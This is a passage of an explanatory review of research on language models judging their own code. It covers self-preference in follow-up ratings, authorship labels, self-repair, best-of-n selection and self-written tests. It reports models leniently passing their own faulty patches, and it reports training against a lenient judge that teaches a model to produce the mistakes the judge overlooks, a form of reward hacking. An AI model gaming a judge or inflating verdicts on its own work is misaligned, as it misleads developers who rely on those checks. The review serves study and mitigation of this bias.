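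The AUROC fell because the failing patches' ratings rose more, by 1.3 points on average compared with 0.7 for the passing ones. It would have stayed the same if every rating had risen by one point. Khullar and colleagues found the same pattern in the real ratings, where GPT-5's wrong patches gained more than its correct ones. The scale may be part of the reason, since a patch already rated 9 can gain only one point.

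The AUROC of 0.99 is consistent with GPT-5's many false passes for its own programs on LiveCodeBench, where each program also came in a separate prompt, because AUROC measures only the order of the ratings. A judge that gave every failing patch a 7 and every passing one a 9 would score a perfect 1, even though a 7 on the rubric means that the patch should pass most of the tests. The failures on SWE-bench may also have been easier to spot.

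### Two conditions with the same score

Khullar and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.99 when GPT-5 rated its own patches in a fresh conversation. They report the same AUROC when Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, which the researchers had placed in the conversation as if Claude had written them.

Only the first condition is the right baseline for the effect of layout, because the judge and the patches stay the same and only the position changes. Comparing the second condition with GPT-5's 0.89 also changes the judge, so the drop could mean that Claude was better at judging these patches, although this is unlikely because GPT-5 reached 0.99 in a fresh conversation.

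The second figure is also less certain. The researchers give it for both the next turn and the same reply, but elsewhere they say they present no same-reply results for other models' code. This doesn't affect the next-turn figure.

### Why tests on other models' code miss the problem

The second condition shows that putting a patch in the judge's own reply isn't enough to distort the ratings. Models also rated each other's patches, and the ratings rose most when the judge and author were the same model. If the follow-up question merely sounded friendlier than the request in the fresh conversation, ratings of other models' patches should have risen just as much.

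A developer can easily overlook this bias. Suppose a team wants its coding agent to check its own work with a follow-up question, and tests the question on a fixed set of patches by other models. The ratings may separate good patches from bad ones very well, and the team may use them to set its merge threshold. Once the agent rates its own patches, a larger share of the faulty ones will pass than in the test.

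Khullar and colleagues take the difference as a sign that models recognise their own answers in some way. That would be surprising for GPT-5, which never identified a program as its own when Barkhordar and Thapa asked it directly. The difference may also come from how the model interprets the bug report. Its patch may reflect an interpretation that it keeps without question in the next turn, while in a fresh conversation it has to work out the problem again. Another model's faulty patch may conflict with the judge's interpretation in either kind of conversation. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

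Position alone seems to matter in a related task. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) placed errors in a model's own output and tested whether the model corrected them as it continued. Models often missed errors there that they corrected when the errors came from outside. The average "blind spot", a measure of this shortfall, was 64.5%, and for Claude Sonnet 4 it was 41.4%. Following the error with a word that signals a correction reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, so the models could evidently correct many of these errors. But continuing a text is a different task from rating it on request, so the result may not carry over to code review.

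*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) compared review sessions directly and found a smaller effect. Claude Opus 4.6 looked for 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of its own work, including ten Python functions. Reviews in a fresh session averaged an F1 of 28.6, against 27.1 for a single review with the full conversation available, and the difference was not significant. On code alone, the scores were 40.7 and 37.0. A second review in the same session scored 21.7 overall, clearly worse than a fresh-session review.

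An earlier version of Song's paper also reported a significant advantage over the single review, but the advantage disappeared after Song excluded one run whose records could not be verified. The small difference doesn't contradict Khullar and colleagues, because the errors were planted. If models are lenient mainly toward their own mistakes, an experiment with planted errors will underestimate the bias.

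### Telling the judge who wrote the code

Khullar and colleagues also tested the effect of stating who wrote the patch. In fresh conversations, they told the judge that it had written the patch, that another model had, or nothing about the author. A given model's average ratings typically differed by less than half a point out of 10 across these conditions. Placing the patch in the model's own output changed the ratings much more. The judges were rating the security risk of insecure patches, so the result may not hold exactly for correctness.

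Which company made the model that wrote the code doesn't seem to matter much either. *The Quiet Bundling*, a 2026 study of coding agents, gave 25 Python snippets of varying quality to Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, and to OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.3. The study randomly labelled each snippet as the work of Claude, Codex or a human programmer, or left it unlabelled. Claude rated code labelled as Claude's and as Codex's about equally. Codex rated code labelled as its own slightly higher than code labelled as Claude's, but the study found no meaningful favouritism by either agent towards its own company's model. Both agents gave the highest ratings to code labelled as human-written.

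These agents rated snippets supplied to them, not code they had written earlier in the conversation. Their fairness towards company labels therefore doesn't show that they would fairly judge patches they had just written.

Telling a model who wrote the code can affect its verdict without producing self-preference. *Do LLMs have opinions about other LLMs* (2026) asked three open models whether to merge code at once or test it first, and changed only the name of the model that had supposedly submitted it. In English, Qwen3.6-27B was less likely to merge code attributed to its own family than code attributed to other models it knew. GPT-oss-120B became more cautious whichever model the prompt named, but least so for OpenAI's models.

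The effects were small in absolute terms, as was the effect of the bugs. Without a model name, Qwen's probability of merging was 0.16 for correct code and 0.09 for buggy code. Adding an invented name raised that probability by 0.08 on average, about as much as removing the bug did. The reviewers ran with reasoning mode off, which may have made them rely more on such cues.

Better evidence that a label can cause favouritism comes from outside code. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models choose 20 story elements from a list of 200 and then rate one another's choices on a seven-point scale. The models wrote no text, so writing style could not affect the ratings. All ten judges gave higher ratings to choices labelled "your own selection" than to those labelled "another language model", whether or not the label was true.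 The average difference was about 0.4 points.

This result is closer to that of Khullar and colleagues than it first appears, because the two studies used different scales. A difference of 0.4 points is about 7% of a 1-to-7 scale, and half a point is 5% of a 0-to-10 scale. Both studies are compatible with a small effect of stated authorship, which may be easier to detect in matters of taste than in code. Labels affected Llama's verdicts on news summaries much more, but this may have been partly due to the wording of the prompt.

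### Reviewing code in a separate conversation

More reasoning doesn't reliably reduce the bias. Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before giving a security rating and found no consistent change. Reasoning also had mixed effects in pairwise comparisons. Longer reasoning sometimes weakened the layout effect, possibly because it made the situation less like the one in which the model had written the patch.

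The simpler remedy is to copy the patch into a new conversation. Anthropic's *Best practices* for Claude Code recommends this because Claude then "won't be biased toward code it just wrote". Claude Code's review command starts a subagent, a separate run of the model with its own context, which sees the changes and the review criteria but not the reasoning behind them. Anthropic also warns that a reviewer told to look for problems will usually report some even when the code is sound, so the instructions should limit the review to problems that matter.

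A model can find many of its own mistakes when it reviews its code in a new prompt. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.5 its own contest programs in a reviewer prompt, and the share that passed the tests rose from 71.6% to 84.5%. They didn't compare this with a review in the original conversation, so we can't tell whether the new prompt caused the improvement.

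A follow-up question is still tempting because it is easy to set up and takes less computation. The model can reuse its earlier processing of the conversation, whereas in a new one it has to process the bug report and the code again. The saving is minor for a small patch, but it can be large if an agent read many files before writing the patch.

Public GitHub data show no obvious sign that AI review tools treat their own product's code more leniently. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, found 208,145 pull requests (proposed changes to a project) that the same AI product had both written and reviewed. Copilot, Devin and Amazon Q left 58% to 65% more comments on their own product's pull requests than on those of other products, while Codex left about as many on its own as on others. Most of the difference came from a minority of pull requests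 that had very many comments.

The number of comments is a poor measure of strictness. The pull requests may have differed in size or difficulty, and two products can use the same underlying model. The data also don't show whether a reviewer had access to the conversation in which the code was written. Such access lowered GPT-5's accuracy on its own patches.

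## Using a model's verdict to repair, select or train code

A person who reads a lenient verdict can still check the code, but automated systems often act on the verdict directly. They may use it to decide whether a program needs fixing, which of several programs to keep, or which answers to reward in training.

### Repairing failed APPS programs

In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) studied repair on 300 APPS problems: 60 introductory, 180 interview and 60 competition. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote a program, and the researchers ran it on the tests. If it failed, a model received the program and the error message and explained what was wrong. The original model then used the explanation to rewrite the program. The tests determined whether a program failed, so a lenient judge couldn't hide a failure. The experiment measured whether a model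 can work out why its code fails.

Repairs use computation that could go into fresh attempts, so the researchers compared the two at equal numbers of programs. With ten initial programs and one repair each (20 programs in total), GPT-4 was 1.05 times as likely to solve a problem as with 20 fresh attempts. With two initial programs and ten repairs each (22 in total), it was 0.97 times as likely as with 22 fresh attempts. GPT-3.5 hardly benefited from repair.

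Better explanations helped much more. When GPT-4 explained GPT-3.5's failures, GPT-3.5 solved more problems than with its own explanations or with fresh attempts. For GPT-4's own failures, the researchers recruited 16 people to explain 40 failed programs, and GPT-4 wrote 25 repairs for each explanation. These are the shares of repairs that passed the tests:

| Who explained the failure | Introductory | Interview | Competition | All |
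|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 42.6% | 19.3% | 3.7% | 33.3% |
| People | 62.2% | 45.7% | 14.7% | 52.6% |

Of GPT-4's 80 explanations of bugs in its own code, 32 were obviously inaccurate, compared with 7 of the 80 written by people. GPT-4 also never expressed doubt. These results don't necessarily show a bias towards its own code, because GPT-4 may explain other models' bugs just as badly.

### Newer repair experiments

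Newer models are better at repair. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) gave seven of them up to four chances to fix a failed program using the error messages from the tests. All seven improved, by 16 to 30 percentage points on MBPP. For four of the models, Arimbur compared repair with five fresh attempts on HumanEval. Repair did better for Llama 3.3 70B (93.3% against 90.9%) and Llama 4 Scout, equally well for Qwen3 32B, and worse for Llama 3.1 8B (76.8% against 79.9%). HumanEval has only 164 problems, so these differences amount to a few programs.

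Small models may do worse at repair because they tend to repeat their first attempt. In Verma (2026), *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, a coding model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 74.9% of the MBPP+ exercises when it could start afresh up to eight times, but only 68.8% when each retry included its failed program and a note that the program was wrong. Adding the failing input and the expected output made no difference. Across three model sizes, models given their failed program wrote a nearly identical one in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% when they started afresh. For the largest model, with 7 billion parameters, including the failed program no longer reduced the share of exercises solved by a significant amount.

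Showing the models their own correct solutions to other exercises did no harm, so seeing their own code doesn't by itself cause the problem. Verma didn't test whether another model's failed program would cause the same problem.

Without tests, a judge also has to decide whether a program needs repair, and if it wrongly passes a program, the bug remains. In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a judge to support a negative verdict with an input on which the program fails. When they rewarded only correct verdicts, the judge almost stopped running tests, because 85% of the training programs were wrong and it could do well by rejecting most of them. They then gave most of the reward for inputs that broke the program, and the judge's accuracy on a separate set of contest programs rose from 71.4% to 87.4%.

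With this judge's feedback, GPT-OSS-120B reached an expected 385 points on the problems of the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics, enough for a gold medal. With feedback from the official judging system, which usually gives only a verdict or score, it reached 335. As in the 2023 study, more informative feedback led to better repairs.

### Picking the best of eight programs

Another way to use a judge is to generate several programs and submit one that it accepts. Suppose a model writes eight programs for each of two problems. Three of the programs for the first problem are correct, and none of those for the second are. A lenient judge accepts every correct program and 40% of the wrong ones, while thorough tests accept only correct programs:

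| | Lenient judge | Thorough tests |
|---|---|---|
| Problem 1: accepted programs | 3 correct, 2 wrong | 3 correct |
| Problem 1: chance that the submitted program is correct | 60% | 100% |
| Problem 2: chance of accepting at least one program | 98% | 0% |

On the first problem the judge is useful, because a random choice would be right only 37.5% of the time. On the second, it almost always finds a wrong program that it likes. If it accepts a share $f$ of wrong programs and its errors are unrelated, the chance that it accepts at least one of $k$ is

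$$1-(1-f)^k$$

Generating more programs makes the judge more likely to approve at least one, even when none of them works. The chance is 40% for one program and 98% for eight. It will be lower than 98% if all eight contain the same mistake, because the judge will tend to accept all of them or none.

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), Qwen3 1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 LiveCodeBench problems and judged them itself. With one program per problem, the judge's pass rate was 20 percentage points above the true pass rate. When it could choose among 16, the gap grew to 58.8 points, while the share of selected programs that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

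Favouritism is probably not the main cause. In a related test on single programs, Qwen3 1.7B accepted 44.5% of its own wrong programs, but Gemma 3 12B accepted 60.0% of Qwen's wrong programs. The prompt's wording also had a large effect. Under a strict prompt, Llama 3.1 8B, the model in the APPS plot, accepted none of the wrong programs and 10% of the correct ones. Under a more balanced prompt, it accepted 92% of the wrong programs and 97% of the correct ones, so it wasn't a useful judge with either prompt.

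### Training against a judge

Training a model on a judge's verdicts can make it produce more of the mistakes the judge overlooks, whereas selection can only pick from the mistakes the model already makes. Zhou tested this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Zhou had Qwen3 4B write four answers to each question and judge them without an answer key, then used direct preference optimization to train it to favour the kind of answer it had accepted over the kind it had rejected.

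After training, the judge accepted 94% of the answers to new questions, up from 72%, but only 20% were correct, about the same as before. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones, the gap between the judge's pass rate and the true accuracy did not widen, so training on the judge's verdicts evidently caused the earlier widening.

Requiring three judges to agree didn't solve the problem. A panel of Qwen3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, which accepted an answer only if all three did, still accepted 55% of the wrong answers after training, up from 44%. That was the mildest of three runs, and the average was 65%. When Zhou used such a panel as the reward, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The judges overlook some of the same mistakes, and training steers the model writing the answers towards those mistakes.

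The effect doesn't appear every time. With Gemma 3 12B as both author and judge, the judge's pass rate rose significantly in three of five runs.

Zhou gives an upper limit for the gap between the judge's pass rate and the true accuracy. The gap is again unearned credit (accepted wrong answers) minus unrecognised merit (rejected correct ones), so it can't exceed the unearned credit:

$$\text{gap}\;\leq\;(1-a)f\;\leq\;1-a$$

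Here $a$ is the share of answers that are correct, and $f$ is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts. At 21% accuracy, the gap can be at most 79 points, and it reached 73.5.

Zhou calls the limit falsifiable, but it is true by definition, since a judge can't accept more than all of the answers. It can be tested when $a$ is the accuracy before training, because accuracy could fall later and let the gap exceed the limit. The limit also explains why the gap was so large here, since Zhou had made the model answer without reasoning first, which kept its accuracy low. On a related set of problems where the model could reason, its accuracy was 84% and the gap was only 8.6 points.

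Small test suites also reward wrong programs, but in one experiment they did much less damage. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a small model on 250 MBPP exercises, using either the original tests (about three per exercise) or the roughly one hundred extra tests from MBPP+. Of the programs that earned a reward from the original tests but failed the extra ones, 48% had real bugs. The proportion of such programs did not grow during training, and the two trained models scored within 0.2 percentage points of each other on new exercises. The model was small and the training short, so a stronger model might learn to exploit the gaps in the tests.

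A judge could provide a second check on programs that pass weak tests. Zhang found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiMo-v2.5-Pro did this poorly for their own programs, with AUROCs of 0.62 and 0.64, but reached 0.89 and 0.79 on the small model's programs. Neither was clearly better at judging the other's programs than its own. Both models' mistakes seem hard for either judge to detect, though the results don't rule out a small bias towards their own programs.

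### Committing to an answer before judging

Zhou's remedy is to make the judge solve the problem before it uses the answer it is grading. When Zhou only told Qwen3 4B to do this, and to reject when uncertain, it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. Zhou then required it to write down its own answer first, and accepted the answer being graded only if the two matched. The share of wrong answers accepted fell to 1.2%, even though the judge could still see the answer it was grading. When Zhou hid that answer and used the verdicts as the training reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers.

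This fits the earlier finding that GPT-4 graded mathematics best when the prompt contained an answer it had produced separately. A second bound explains why it works. A judge that solves the problem independently accepts a wrong answer only if it arrives at the same wrong answer itself, so

$$f\leq 1-s$$

where $s$ is the judge's own accuracy on the problems where the answer it is grading is wrong. Qwen3 4B solved about 93% of the problems, so it should have accepted at most 7% of the wrong answers. Its 71.9% under the first prompt means that it hadn't really solved them independently.

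The comparison changes the order of the steps and also replaces the judge's opinion with an exact match between two numbers. In the repetition with Gemma's answers, the model that solved the problems could write up to 2,048 tokens, while the ordinary judge could write only 256, so extra reasoning may explain part of the improvement there.

Committing to an answer first should work less well when author and judge are the same model and the author has already done its best. In Zhou's mathematics experiment, the author had to answer without reasoning, so the judge could easily solve problems that the author had got wrong. Suppose instead that a model solves 80 of 100 programming problems and, on a second try, solves 5 of the other 20. Its accuracy on those 20 is then 25%, and the bound allows it to accept up to 75% of its wrong programs. If the second attempt repeats the original mistake, such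 as overlooking the word "distinct", the two answers agree and the model accepts the wrong program. If this happens in 9 of the 15 failed attempts, it accepts 9 of its 20 wrong programs, or 45%.

Zhou's results on code are consistent with this. When Qwen3 1.7B had to sketch its own solution before judging its 16 programs, the gap between the pass rate it assigned and the true one grew from 58.8 to 63.7 points. For Qwen3 8B, judging the same programs, the gap fell from 37.8 to 22.7. The larger judge was better at solving the problems, but it also hadn't written the programs, so the experiment doesn't show which difference mattered. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) emphasises ability, hypothesising that a judge without a reference answer has to solve a task before it can grade it.

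Judging code is also difficult because two correct programs rarely look the same. The judge can't just compare the text of its own program with the one it is grading, though it can run both on the same inputs.

### Tests written by the model

A test also commits a model to an expected output in advance. Running the program then shows whether it produces that output, however convincing the code looks. But the expected output may be wrong.

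Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, had four models write ten tests per problem and then repair their programs whenever a test failed. The table shows the share of MBPP+ exercises solved after two rounds of repair:

| Model | First attempt | Repair with its own tests | Repair with the benchmark's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.5% | 76.5% | 83.1% |
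| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.0% | 75.4% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 71.2% | 63.8% | 78.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 70.6% | 69.0% | 74.3% |

None of the models benefited from using their own tests, mainly because faulty tests led them to change correct programs. On MBPP, 85.6% of GPT-4o's expected outputs were right, but only 58.7% of its test suites were error-free. If the errors had been spread at random, about 21% of the suites would have been error-free. The wrong tests were therefore concentrated on certain problems, which would happen if the model had misread those problems or found them too hard.

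A model's own tests can be more useful on harder problems, where a program that fails them is more likely to be wrong. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o improved from 46.0% to 49.1% when it was told only that its program had failed, without details of the failure that might be wrong.

*Coding Triangle* (2025) gives more direct evidence that a model's tests repeat its misreading of the problem. It found that models' programs passed the models' own tests up to 40% more often than the real tests. When the models supplied only random inputs and the expected outputs came from a correct solution, the difference was at most 5%. The main problem was evidently that the expected outputs agreed with the faulty program, rather than that the inputs were poorly chosen.

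Models write worse tests after seeing a faulty program. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, collected wrong programs by five models, choosing ones with hard-to-detect bugs. Tests written from the task description in a fresh conversation caught only about 25% of the bugs, and tests written after the faulty code caught about 14%. Asking the models to reason step by step or to check their tests didn't close the gap. As with ratings, it is better to write tests in a separate conversation.

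Recent models still struggle to write reliable tests for larger projects. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), four models wrote test suites from a specification alone. Fable 5's suites accepted the correct human-written code in 55.9% of cases, and GPT-5.6's in only 30.1%. Fable 5's suites also rejected only 13.0% of wrong implementations, though this figure covers just seven projects, and Fable 5 had itself produced a wrong implementation for each of them.

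Having another model write the tests isn't always better. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) tested programs that models had repaired after a change to a software interface. Tests by the model that made the repair let through 16.1% of the wrong repairs on average, and tests by other models let through 18.7%. Tests by the small Qwen3 8B let through 24.0% of all wrong repairs, compared with 7.0% for a separate test writer that hadn't seen the repairs. The test writer's ability seems to matter more than whether it also wrote the code.
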